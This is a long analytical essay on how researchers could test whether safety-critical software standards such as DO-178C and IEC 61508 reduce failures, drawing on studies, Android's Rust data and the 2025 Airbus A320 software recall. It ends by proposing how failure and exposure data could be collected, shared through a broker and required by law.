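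Each meaning requires different evidence. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would keep building safe software if the standards disappeared. If so, a comparison of good teams with and without a standard would show no benefit, even if the standard kept bad teams' software off aircraft. To detect that benefit, researchers would have to study the developers and products that assessors rejected.

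### The text, its application or a common recipe

Researchers can examine the text of a standard without asking any company for data. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly (2013) did this for the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. They rewrote the standard as an argument that a conforming product is secure enough and looked for gaps in it. They found 121 problems, ranging from vague wording to not requiring evidence that would have made the conclusion much more convincing. This kind of review can identify where a standard could fail, but it doesn't measure how often a gap lets a real fault through.

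Researchers who study a standard as companies apply it can capture such effects, including those of lenient assessors and unusual interpretations. But they need the companies' records, and the results may be out of date if developers have since changed their methods.

Researchers can also study what Graydon and Holloway call a recipe, a set of practices that developers commonly use to conform to a standard. A typical recipe includes written requirements at several levels of detail, reviews to check that each level matches the one above, and tests of individual parts and of the whole system. Most standards let developers choose their methods, so two conforming products may have little in common. Results for a recipe, however, apply wherever developers use it. But these results leave out the effects of certification itself. Programmers may follow the same recipe more carefully when they know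 an outsider will check their work.

For a regulator deciding whether to trust certificates, the most relevant thing to test is the standard as applied, but a developer choosing how to build a product would learn more from a study of recipes.

### Four strategies and their weaknesses

The most direct way to test a software standard is to measure its effect, for example by counting the dangerous faults found after release in software built to different standards. Researchers can do this without knowing how a standard works. But accidents are usually too rare for a useful count, and companies are reluctant to release their records. Aircraft software built to DO-178C also does different jobs from factory software built to IEC 61508, which makes their fault counts hard to compare.

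Researchers can instead test each technique the standard requires and infer the standard's value from the results. They might plant known faults in a program, ask programmers to inspect it and count how many faults the programmers find. Such experiments can show cause and effect, but few exist, and volunteers rarely have time to work on anything as large as a flight-control system. Separate results may also not show how well the techniques work together. Suppose a code review and a set of tests each find half the faults in a program. Together they find three-quarters if they work independently, but only half if they find the same ones.

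It may be easier to check a condition that a standard needs in order to work. For example, assessors need to interpret each requirement the same way, or the meaning of a certificate will depend on who issued it. A survey could reveal such differences. Checks like this can expose a bad standard, but passing them doesn't show that a standard works, because it may still fail for a reason nobody has thought of.

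The remaining strategy is to check whether a standard has solved a known problem. Suppose several control systems responded too slowly, and the next edition of a standard added a requirement about response times. Researchers could count late responses in products built to each edition. Fewer late responses under the new edition would suggest that the requirement helped, but the count would not include any new problems the requirement caused.

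### Requirements that assessors cannot check objectively

A standard can be tested against outcomes only if assessors can tell whether a product conforms to it. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) came across more than 250 software engineering standards and found no evidence that any were effective. They were more concerned that the wording of most standards made it impossible to find out whether they were effective.

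Fenton and Neil examined IEC 1508, the draft that became IEC 61508. One requirement was that source code "shall be readable, understandable, and testable". A developer can't tell from this how readable the code has to be, and two competent assessors could disagree about whether it conforms. Many of the draft's requirements were similarly subjective, although Fenton and Neil thought the draft was better than most software standards. By contrast, they judged that assessors could objectively check all 28 requirements in the British safety standard for pushchairs.

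The pushchair standard also dealt entirely with the product, and 11 of its requirements concerned properties, such as safety, that depend on how people use the pushchair. DEF STAN 00-55, a British defence standard for safety-critical software, had 115 requirements. Of these, 88 concerned the development process, 13 concerned resources such as staff and tools, and 14 concerned internal features of documents and code. None directly specified how safely or reliably the finished software had to work.

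Developers and assessors can agree on precise substitutes for a vague requirement such as readability. Fenton and Neil suggest a minimum ratio of commented to uncommented code, or a rating by a qualified reviewer who spends at least three hours on each part of the program. Two assessors would agree on whether a program met either rule, but they would not know whether following the rule made the program safer. A programmer could meet the minimum ratio with useless comments.

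Fenton and Neil recommend dividing large standards into "ministandards", each covering one activity or product, and checking whether closer conformance to each one brings greater benefits. Ministandards would be easier to test, but testing them separately could miss benefits that come from using several practices together.

IEC 61508 also links its four safety integrity levels to failure rates. For systems that run continuously, the target at the highest level is between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion. The target at the lowest level is a thousand times less strict. For software, the standard recommends more rigorous methods at higher levels. For example, the draft highly recommended that an independent person validate software at the lowest level and that an independent organisation do so at the highest.

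An outside organisation may well find more faults, but this doesn't show that all the recommended methods together reduce failures a thousandfold. Bishop notes that there is "very little empirical evidence" that conforming to the highest level achieves a rate as low as one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The level is therefore a more reliable guide to how much care the developers should have taken than to how often the software will fail.

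### A comparison of two assurance levels

DO-178B requires the most checking for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and slightly less for Level B. If the extra checking helps, Level A code should contain fewer faults than similar Level B code. Andy German led a group that advised Britain's defence ministry on aircraft software. In 2003 he reported a rare direct comparison of the two levels in CrossTalk, a defence software engineering journal.

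Analysts had examined the code without running it, a method called static analysis. The software controlled flight, engines, fuel, brakes and other functions, and individual systems ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code. German reported no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B code, but the article does not give a rate for either level.

The main requirement that Level A adds to Level B is a more demanding type of test coverage, in which testers have to show that each condition can change the result on its own. Suppose a program should sound an alarm if an aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. Testers need three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up.

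Anomaly rates varied far more between programming languages, as this selection of the CrossTalk figures shows.

| Language | Average anomalies per thousand lines | Worst program | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 26 to 167 | 500 | 12.5 |
| Pascal | 50 | 167 | 50 |
| Ada | 25 | 50 | 4.8 |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada | 4 | Not given | Not given |

The best C and Ada figures came from automatically generated code. Only about 1 percent of all anomalies had safety implications, so the total number of anomalies is a poor measure of a program's safety.

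Dewi Daniels, who worked on the analysis of the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, rejects the conclusion about levels. Daniels (2019) writes in *Thorough Test Suite?* that the tight schedule forced analysts to examine the code before its developers had tested it. Some of the code may have been through the full DO-178B verification process, but most had not. This objection is convincing, especially because Levels A and B differ mainly in their testing, and an analysis done before that testing cannot show how well it works.

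Even with finished code, the comparison would have tested only a small difference. DO-178C, the current edition, has 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for Level B and 26 for Level D, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014). Finding that Level A was no better than Level B would therefore reveal little about whether the standard as a whole works. Comparing Levels A and D would be more informative, if researchers could find software at both levels that did similar jobs.

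The language figures also need caution. Daniels (2014), in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, recalls about seven categories of anomaly, from faults that affected flight safety to spelling mistakes in documents. Only one program was written in SPARK, and SPARK specialists had helped Lockheed write it. Suppliers varied so much that the best C program had a lower anomaly rate than the average Ada program.

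Daniels analysed the worst program, which had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its design did not match its requirements, and its code did not match its design. A different language would probably not have helped. Daniels understood that Lockheed cancelled the contract and bought the part from another supplier. If so, the outside analysis improved the aircraft by exposing a bad supplier. Comparing only the software finally installed would miss that benefit.

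*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) proposes a fairer test in which two teams verify the same open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. One team would verify it to Level D. The other would verify it to Level C, then do the extra work for Level B, and then for Level A. Researchers would compare the faults found at each stage with the effort spent. Using the same software removes differences between products, but with only two teams, a difference in skill could affect the results. The experiment would also miss any benefit of following the standard while writing the software.

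Daniels wants the experiment because companies want to drop some of DO-178B's objectives to save money. Without knowing why the standard seems to work, they might drop one that prevents accidents.

### Testing confidence instead of accidents

In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, McDermid (2014) considers it infeasible to test standards by their effect on accidents. The relevant failure rates are too low to measure, and a project's safety also depends on its engineers, managers, tools and resources. McDermid would instead test whether a standard reduces uncertainty, and whether its higher levels reduce uncertainty more than its lower levels.

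Analysts would evaluate a standard by writing out the argument that a program is safe and listing the doubts that remain. Suppose a developer claims that tests show a program meets its safety requirements. The tests may have missed an error such as dividing by zero. A code review or an automated tool could address that doubt, but the reviewer might be careless or the tool might be faulty. If a higher level of the standard leaves the same doubts as a lower one, the extra work is hard to justify.

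McDermid suggests starting with an expert review, then running an artificial experiment, perhaps with students, and finally studying company data. He expects some standards to fail, such as the European standard for railway software. The expert review would be cheap and could identify levels that add nothing. But it can't show that a standard prevents failures, because experts may overlook the doubts that matter most. Their judgment could be tested by having them predict which products will have the most faults after release, then comparing their predictions with the faults recorded.

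Rushby and colleagues offer a way to connect confidence with failures in service. They treat conformance as evidence that a program contains no fault that could cause a serious failure. More checking makes a regulator more confident that the program is fault-free in this sense. The probability that it completes n flights without a serious failure is then:

P(no failures in n flights) = p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^n

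Here p is the probability that the program is fault-free, and q is the probability that a faulty program fails on any one flight. Suppose p is 0.99 and q is one in 10,000. The chance of completing 1,000 flights without a failure is about 99.9 percent. Over 100 million flights it is 99 percent, because a faulty program would almost certainly have failed by then. The chance never falls below p, however long the aircraft flies. By contrast, if we knew only that a program fails less than once in a million flights, there could still be up to 100 failures in 100 million flights.

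A regulator also needs some protection in case the program has a fault, and flights already completed provide it. Under the most pessimistic assumption about q, Rushby and colleagues find that the probability of no failures is well above p if p is more than 0.9 and the program has already completed more than a tenth of the n flights. About 1,000 test flights could therefore support a prediction for roughly the first 10,000 flights. If those went well, they would support a prediction for 100,000, and three more tenfold steps would reach 100 million.

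The calculation helps explain how a regulator can reasonably approve an aircraft without waiting for billions of hours of evidence, but it requires a believable value of p. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 conforming systems they would expect to ever fail because of a particular kind of fault. Researchers could also count how many such systems have been in service without such a failure.

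That count would be a demanding outcome test. If the zero-failure bound is applied to systems instead of hours, researchers would need about 300 conforming systems without such a failure to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 100 fails. Some of those systems could still contain rare faults that have not yet surfaced. The count would also show only whether conformance predicts safety, not whether conformance causes it. Prediction may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to approve an aircraft, but not for a committee deciding whether it can safely remove a requirement.

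### How large a study would have to be

Researchers can compare failure rates directly when failures are fairly common. Suppose software built without a standard fails twice per million hours and software built with it fails once. Researchers observe both groups for the same number of hours. They want at most a 5 percent chance of finding a difference if the standard has no effect, and an 80 percent chance of finding one if it halves the rate.

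If the standard has no effect, each failure is equally likely to come from either group. If it halves the rate, two-thirds of failures should come from the group without it. The number of failures needed to tell these possibilities apart is approximately:

N = [(1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) / (⅔ − ½)]²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent targets. The result is about 69 failures in total. The two groups together produce three failures for every million hours that each runs, so each group needs about 23 million hours, or about 2,600 copies running continuously for a year.

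The same method gives the figures for other failure rates.

| Failures per million hours without and with the standard | Failures needed in total | Hours needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 69 | 23,000 |
| 2 and 1 | 69 | 23 million |
| 1.1 and 1 | About 3,460 | 1.6 billion |
| 0.002 and 0.001 | 69 | 23 billion |

The last row is close to the rates that aviation requires for catastrophic failures. The world's civil jets fly about 50 million hours a year, so they would take around 920 years to supply enough hours for both groups. McDermid is therefore right about accidents of this kind, but not about the more frequent failures that interrupt a service or force a restart.

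These figures assume that failures are independent, which is a serious problem for software. If all 2,600 copies in a group run the same program, the study compares only two programs, and the difference could come from the teams that wrote them rather than from the standard. If the standard deviation of failure rates between programs in each group equals the group's average rate, then by a rough calculation researchers would need about 40 different programs in each group to detect a halving of the average rate, even if they knew every program's failure rate exactly.

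The choice of programs matters as much as the number. Developers often follow a strict standard because their product is dangerous, so conforming and non-conforming products may do very different jobs. Assigning projects to the standard at random would solve this, but few companies would agree to it for a large system. Researchers could more easily arrange 80 small student projects, although the results might not apply to professional work. Researchers would also have to correct for differences in reporting, since a standard that requires thorough fault records could make conforming products look worse.

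### Memory-safe languages on Android

Google's use of memory-safe programming languages in Android, its phone operating system, shows that outcome data can test a software practice. The faults these languages should prevent are common and easy to classify, and Android contains code written both in these languages and in others.

In C and C++, a mistake can make a program write beyond the memory set aside for it or use memory it has already released. An attacker can sometimes exploit this to take over a device. Rust, another language, prevents most such mistakes because its compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program, rejects code that could contain them. Programmers can relax some of these checks in sections marked "unsafe", which make up about 4 percent of Android's Rust code.

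ThreatDown, a security company's website, reports that Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022. By 2024 there were fewer than 50, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 percent to 24 percent over roughly the same period. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by more than three-quarters between 2019 and 2024, so the drop in their share was not due only to other vulnerabilities becoming more common.

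This trend does not show how much of the improvement came from Rust, because Google also used tools to find faults and added defences that make faults harder to exploit. Meanwhile, engineers were finding and fixing faults in the older C and C++ code.

Comparing the languages within Android is more informative. By late 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust. Engineers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them, or 0.2 per million lines, and they found it before the affected code was publicly released. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines, and Vander Stoep describes the reduction as more than a thousandfold.

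A rate based on one event is very uncertain. A single vulnerability could have occurred by chance even if the expected number were as high as 5.6, or about 1.1 per million lines. That rate would still be about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

The figure of 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines is a bigger source of doubt. Android contains many millions of lines of C and C++, so at this density it would have thousands of vulnerabilities, or decades' worth at the 2019 rate. Google may have included faults that never appeared in its public security bulletins, but it does not explain the calculation. Rust's advantage doesn't depend on the exact figure, though. Even if C and C++ had only ten vulnerabilities per million lines, the Rust code would have had about 50 at the same density, instead of one.

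The Rust code is also newer, so attackers and researchers have had less time to examine it, and Google may have used Rust for different tasks. These differences could exaggerate the benefit, but to explain the whole gap they would have to hide nearly all the faults in the Rust code. The evidence that Rust greatly reduces this kind of fault is therefore strong, but the evidence for a thousandfold reduction is much weaker.

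Google also measured how often engineers had to reverse a change. For medium and large changes, they reversed Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. The reversal rate is closer to a measure of failure, and it can reflect mistakes unrelated to memory. Google compared changes of similar size by its own Android developers, many of whom used both languages. But Google did not assign the tasks at random, and adding a new Rust component may be easier than changing old C++ code that many other parts of Android depend on.

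Counts of vulnerabilities also depend on how hard people look for them. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers used AI tools to find memory-safety bugs in Rust's core libraries. Ordinary Rust code with no "unsafe" section could trigger some of these bugs. The finding confirms that Rust does not eliminate such faults, but without a similar search of C++ libraries, it does not show that the two languages are closer than Google's figures suggest.

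Monthly totals can change even more abruptly. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) and *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) report an eightfold increase in one month. Android's code can't have become eight times worse in that time, but better search tools and the timing of fixes might explain some of the increase. As AI tools find more old faults, comparisons between languages will need to account for search effort as well as lines of code. Researchers could do this by running the same tool for the same length of time on Rust and C++ programs of similar age and purpose.

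## The data to collect and how to obtain them

Attempts to test software standards repeatedly lack data on which version failed, how much it was used, and how its developers built it. Usually someone knows each of these facts. The operator saw the failure, the developer knows which standard it followed, and one of them can count the copies in use. But different organisations hold these facts, and nobody is required to combine them.

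### A minimum record

An outcome test needs at least three tables, for failures, systems and exposure. Every row has a code for the system and its version, so an analyst can match a failure with the hours that version ran and the standard its developers followed. Each failure also needs its own code, so that it is counted only once when several firms report it.

| Failures: field | Question that nobody can answer without it |
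|---|---|
| Time | Did failures become rarer after a rule or a version changed? |
| Version, with hardware and settings | Which other copies have the same fault? |
| Trigger | What conditions should testers reproduce? |
| Effect | Did the system stop, or keep running and give wrong answers? |
| Severity | Does a standard prevent serious failures or only trivial ones? |
| How detected | What kinds of failure are people likely to miss? |
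| Type of fault | Which practice could have caught it? |
| When introduced | Did the fault come with the original design or a later change? |
| Fix | Which copies are safe now, and did the repair cause new faults? |
| Recurrence | Did the fix work? |

| Systems: field | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Function | Which systems do similar enough jobs to compare? |
| Size | Does a program fail more often only because it is larger? |
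| Age | Did a standard help, or had users already found the worst faults? |
| Standard and assurance level | Do conforming products fail less often? |
| Practices used, including AI tools that write or review code | Which part of the work makes the difference? |
| Supplier | Is the standard responsible, or the kind of company that follows it? |

| Exposure: field | Question that nobody can answer without it |
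|---|---|
| Copies in use, by version | How many users could one fault reach? |
| Hours or demands, by version | What is the failure rate? |

The record should cover only failures after release. Graydon and Holloway point out that one developer may log every defect while another logs only those found after the first round of tests, which makes their totals hard to compare. The record must also allow "unknown" as a cause, because people who have to choose a cause will guess when they don't know it.

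The systems table must include systems that did not fail. Suppose 60 percent of the failed systems in a database conformed to a standard. If 60 percent of all systems also conform, the standard seems to make no difference, but if 75 percent do, it may work well.

A register of every system would answer this but could take years to build. Epidemiologists have a cheaper method, the case-control study. For each system that failed, researchers pick at random a few similar systems that were in use at the same time and did not fail, and find out how their developers built them. Suppose 12 of 20 failed systems conformed, and so did 45 of 60 that had not failed. Then:

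odds ratio = (12 / 8) / (45 / 15) = 0.5

The odds of failure were half as high for conforming systems as for nonconforming ones. With so few systems, the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.17 to 1.5, so chance could explain the result. Ten times as many systems in the same proportions would narrow the interval to between 0.36 and 0.70. The method does not give a failure rate. Careful companies may also be more likely to conform, which would bias the comparison. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing products from the same supplier.

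### The record for one Airbus failure

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark, cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet, when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site that republishes the US investigators' findings. The suspected cause was one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll.

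Twenty-nine days later, Airbus told airlines to replace software version L104 with the earlier L103+ before the next flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA made this compulsory the same day. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change.

The public documents fill in much of the minimum record, but large parts remain private or unsettled.

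| Field | Public | Private or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17:48 UTC, 30 October 2025 | |
| Version | L104 on ELAC B hardware, with part numbers | |
| Trigger | Airbus suspects solar radiation | Test results behind that view |
| Effect | Nose dropped for 4–5 seconds | Full flight-recorder data |
| Severity | 22 minor injuries; at worst, loads beyond the aircraft's structural limits | How likely the worst case was |
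| How detected | Fault message, then flight-recorder data | Whether other aircraft logged milder faults |
| Type of fault | Possible weakness in the software's design | The code and the exact fault |
| When introduced | With L104, according to Airbus | The change responsible |
| Fix | L103+ or another unaffected version | What a corrected L104 would need |
| Recurrence | Official notices cite one event | Any later reports to Airbus |
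| Function | Pitch and roll control | |
| Size and age | | Lines of code and development history |
| Standard and level | The worst case implies the strictest level | Certification records |
| Practices | | Reviews and tests, including for radiation |
| Supplier | Thales made the computer | Who wrote the suspect function |
| Copies in use | About 6,000 aircraft, two computers each | Aircraft-by-aircraft list |
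| Hours | | Flight hours with L104 |

Aviation has the best data for the version field. Mechanics could identify L104 from the computer's part number, and Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) lists the affected aircraft by modification number. The version alone would not have identified those aircraft, because older A320s with L104 were on the list only if they also had upturned wingtips or a particular setting for reducing loads on the wings. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 US aircraft, of which about 550 needed the change. The FAA estimated three hours' work and $255 in labour per aircraft, but had no figure for parts. Airlines had to tell Airbus within a week of finishing each aircraft, so Airbus could track the change across the fleet.

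Airbus marked that alert confidential, but outsiders can read it because a website posted a copy. The official directive gives part numbers but refers readers to the alert for the affected configurations.

The trigger is disputed. Airbus blamed intense solar radiation, which can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, found this puzzling because radiation at that altitude was normal that day. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. It also reports that Airbus reached its diagnosis by testing possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruling out everything except radiation. The US investigation was still open when the preliminary report came out in January 2026, so the record should mark the trigger as suspected and name who suspects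 it.

The answer affects how to measure exposure. If ordinary cosmic rays can trigger the fault, flight hours are a reasonable measure, perhaps adjusted for altitude and route. If only a solar storm can trigger it, most flight hours are irrelevant. On 11 November, before the recall, a solar storm briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times its normal level while aircraft with L104 were still flying. Airlines could check whether their ELACs logged more faults that day, which may help decide between the two.

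A form that made investigators choose between random and systematic failure would also lose information here. A particle strike is random, but software that can't cope with one has a systematic fault, shared by every aircraft with the same version and configuration. Airbus found no such weakness in earlier software on the same type of computer. A participant in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, was astonished that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". Similarly, the British air traffic system's original software contained a check that the rewrite left out.

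FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes L104 as designed to protect against loss of control in flight, so going back to L103+ may have removed one danger and restored another. To compare these dangers, analysts would need failures and flight hours for both versions.

Nobody outside the industry can calculate L104's failure rate, and one failure would not be enough to estimate it precisely. For example, if 6,000 aircraft had flown eight hours a day with L104 for a year, they would have accumulated about 17.5 million hours. One failure in that time is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 3 million hours to one in 700 million. As with the Comet, the case for the fix therefore depends on understanding the mechanism.

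The record should keep dated revisions of the injury count, because the NTSB first reported ten injuries and later 22, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. Whether that event counts as a recurrence depends on how the database classifies events. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down and injured more than 100 people, an event that Ryden and Dyer call "uncannily similar". Australian investigators traced it to software that mishandled false sensor readings, and they thought radiation was extremely unlikely to have caused those readings. The JetBlue event would therefore be a recurrence if events were classified by effect, but might not be if they were classified by fault.

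### Who should hold the data

A regulator can compel companies to report and can already see some confidential records. But it can also punish companies, which gives their engineers a reason to write as little as possible. Companies may speak more freely in an industry pool, but the worst ones can stay out, and the members decide which questions anyone may ask.

Graydon and Holloway suggest a trusted broker, an organisation that would combine companies' data, remove identifying details and pass the result to researchers under agreed conditions. Researchers would first say which data they need, and companies would say which they have and their terms for releasing them. PARTS, the partnership behind the emergency-braking study, is a working example outside the software industry, with the non-profit MITRE as the broker between the carmakers and the regulator. The crash reports came from the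 police, so the carmakers did not control the evidence about outcomes.

Removing names often fails to hide a company in a small industry. Anyone who read about the JetBlue flight in the news could recognize it from an entry for "a single-aisle airliner, nose-down movement at 35,000 feet, 22 injuries". Totals can also reveal a company's figures. If two suppliers report a total of 30 failures, the one that had 12 can work out that its rival had 18.

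The broker should therefore keep the detailed tables and run analyses on them for researchers. It would replace each supplier's name with a code unique to that supplier and used in every table, and release a result only if it drew on, say, five or more suppliers. In industries with fewer than five, the broker could combine several years or several kinds of product, or release a finding only with every supplier's consent. These restrictions would prevent some useful comparisons.

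Companies' lawyers would probably object first to the legal exposure. Graydon and Holloway mention the fear that released data could help someone press a claim. A law could keep the broker's copy out of court while leaving the company's original records open to disclosure. US law already makes roughly this distinction for hospitals, protecting their reports to patient-safety organisations but not the underlying medical records. Without the distinction, a company like Fujitsu could send its error log to a broker and then claim that the log was privileged.

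A collection of unrepaired faults in important systems would also attract hackers. Outcome tests rarely need the exact input that makes a program fail, so the supplier could keep that detail until it had a fix and give the broker only a general description. Members of a National Research Council committee, however, argued that accident reports should include the software itself whenever possible, and that anyone who objects should have to justify withholding it. That rule suits the investigation of a single failure, where experts need to check the reasoning, but it is a poor rule for a pool of thousands of failures.

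The committee left open whether federal agencies should run central databases or local specialists should oversee software in their own field. Central databases make comparisons easier, but local specialists may better understand what the entries mean. A broker could combine the two by having hospital or aviation specialists classify fault reports before sending them to a central database.

### Getting companies to take part

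Reporting laws already cover many failures but seldom require data on exposure, which is how much the software was used. The simplest change would be to add the software version to existing forms and require manufacturers to report each year how many copies of each version were in use and for how many hours. California's rules on testing self-driving cars already require reports of both failures and exposure.

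A company could inflate its exposure figure as easily as it could underreport failures. If half the installed copies are idle and the company counts them all, its failure rate will look half as high as it is. The law would have to define an hour of use, for example as an hour in which the program handled at least one request, and let auditors compare the reported total with server logs.

Small companies could fairly object to the cost of reporting. At three hours per report and $100 an hour, reporting 200 failures a year would cost $60,000. To reduce this, the law could require a full report on every serious failure but only on a random tenth of minor ones. Analysts would multiply the count of these sampled reports by ten to estimate the total number of minor failures. Collecting most exposure data takes little labour once a program records its own running time.

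The National Research Council committee was reluctant to support rules that might force companies to reveal proprietary information, and put more hope in buyers asking suppliers for data. It relied on an argument from economics that sellers gain little by providing quality that buyers can't judge before they pay. The committee thought that buyers of an ordinary operating system could reasonably ask for a list of known defects, the rate at which new ones appear and how quickly the supplier repairs them. For more critical software, they could ask about staff qualifications and defect rates on earlier projects. The committee also expected buyers to learn something from whether a supplier was willing to answer.

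Governments and large hospital groups could require the minimum record in their contracts, along with permission to send it to a broker. Without that permission, each customer would learn only about its own copies of the software. A small clinic has little power to demand such terms but would benefit if a larger buyer obtained them. Better information still might not change what people buy. The committee cites a study of American health plans in which consumers paid more attention to other patients' ratings than to objective measures of care.

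Insurers have a financial reason to learn which software fails. Their claims provide a count of failures, and their customer numbers provide a rough measure of exposure. Hartford's boiler inspectors, who also worked for an insurer, produced a long public record. Software insurers could offer lower premiums to customers who record which versions they run and for how many hours, although the discount might not be large enough to persuade them. Claims also leave out losses too small to insure, and insurers may prefer to keep the data private if it helps them set prices better than their competitors.

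### What the new liability law can add

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will give people in the EU a stronger way to obtain evidence after a product harms them. It replaces product-liability rules from 1985 and treats software as a product. According to Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024), it covers software inside other products, stand-alone programs, online services and AI systems. The directive applies to products placed on the market on or after 9 December, a day earlier than in the original text, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected. Products already on the market before then stay under the old rules.

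Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted* explains that a person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer may try to prove otherwise. This gives manufacturers a strong incentive to hand over records they have. The incentive is weaker for records they never kept, and a nervous company might respond by writing down fewer near misses. Rules that require companies to keep logs would make the court's power to order disclosure more useful.

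The directive will still produce a poor statistical record. It compensates only individuals and does not cover purely financial losses, so a factory that stops for a day because of a scheduling program would have to rely on its contract. Courts can keep trade secrets confidential, and many cases will probably settle before a judgment. The cases will also cover only products that allegedly caused harm, with no comparable set of products that did not. The directive's main value for research may be indirect, because a manufacturer that expects to defend its software in court has a reason to record versions, tests and fixes carefully. The manufacturer could give a broker the same records at little extra cost.

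### An order of work

Some of this work could start immediately, while the most informative studies need cooperation or new law.

| Step | What it requires | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify the software faults in public aviation directives and medical recalls | Researchers' time | How many known dangerous faults arrived with updates |
| 2. Keep the three tables inside one company | A manager's decision | Whether a practice reduces that company's failures |
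| 3. Run a case-control study across companies | A broker and contracts | Whether conforming systems have lower odds of failing |
| 4. Add the record to large contracts and insurance policies | Cooperation from buyers and insurers | Failure rates for the products they cover |
| 5. Require exposure data by version | New law | Failure rates across an industry, including companies that would not volunteer |

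The first step would be to extend to aviation the old FDA study in which most faults behind software recalls came from later changes. Aviation directives are public, so researchers could use them to check whether L104 was unusual or whether upgrades often introduce dangerous faults. But like the FDA study, the directives would not show how risky the average upgrade is.

A single company can also run an experiment because it knows about all its changes, including the harmless ones. It could choose at random which changes receive an extra review, then count how many in each group its engineers later have to reverse. If the review cut reversals from 10 percent of changes to 5 percent, about 430 changes in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Many large companies make that many changes in a week. The result would apply to that company's engineers and products, so other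 companies would need to repeat the experiment.

The cross-company study should begin with frequent failures, such as forced restarts of hospital or factory software. It should also compare practices across many versions. A failure rate for one version may be out of date within weeks, but evidence that a type of review catches a type of fault can remain useful after the program studied is no longer in use. That evidence will also become outdated, particularly if AI tools change how developers write code, so the broker would have to repeat the study every few years.

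Contracts and insurance could then supply exposure data for whole classes of product while legislators decide whether to make reporting compulsory. A reporting law should start with software that can kill people or interrupt essential services, and should protect the broker's copy of the data without protecting the originals. It would be most useful if it took effect at least two years before the next edition of a major standard, so that researchers could compare failure rates before and after the new edition, both in products that had to follow it and in similar products that did not. If the rates fell equally in both groups, the standards committee would have reason to reconsider the new requirements, starting with the most expensive.
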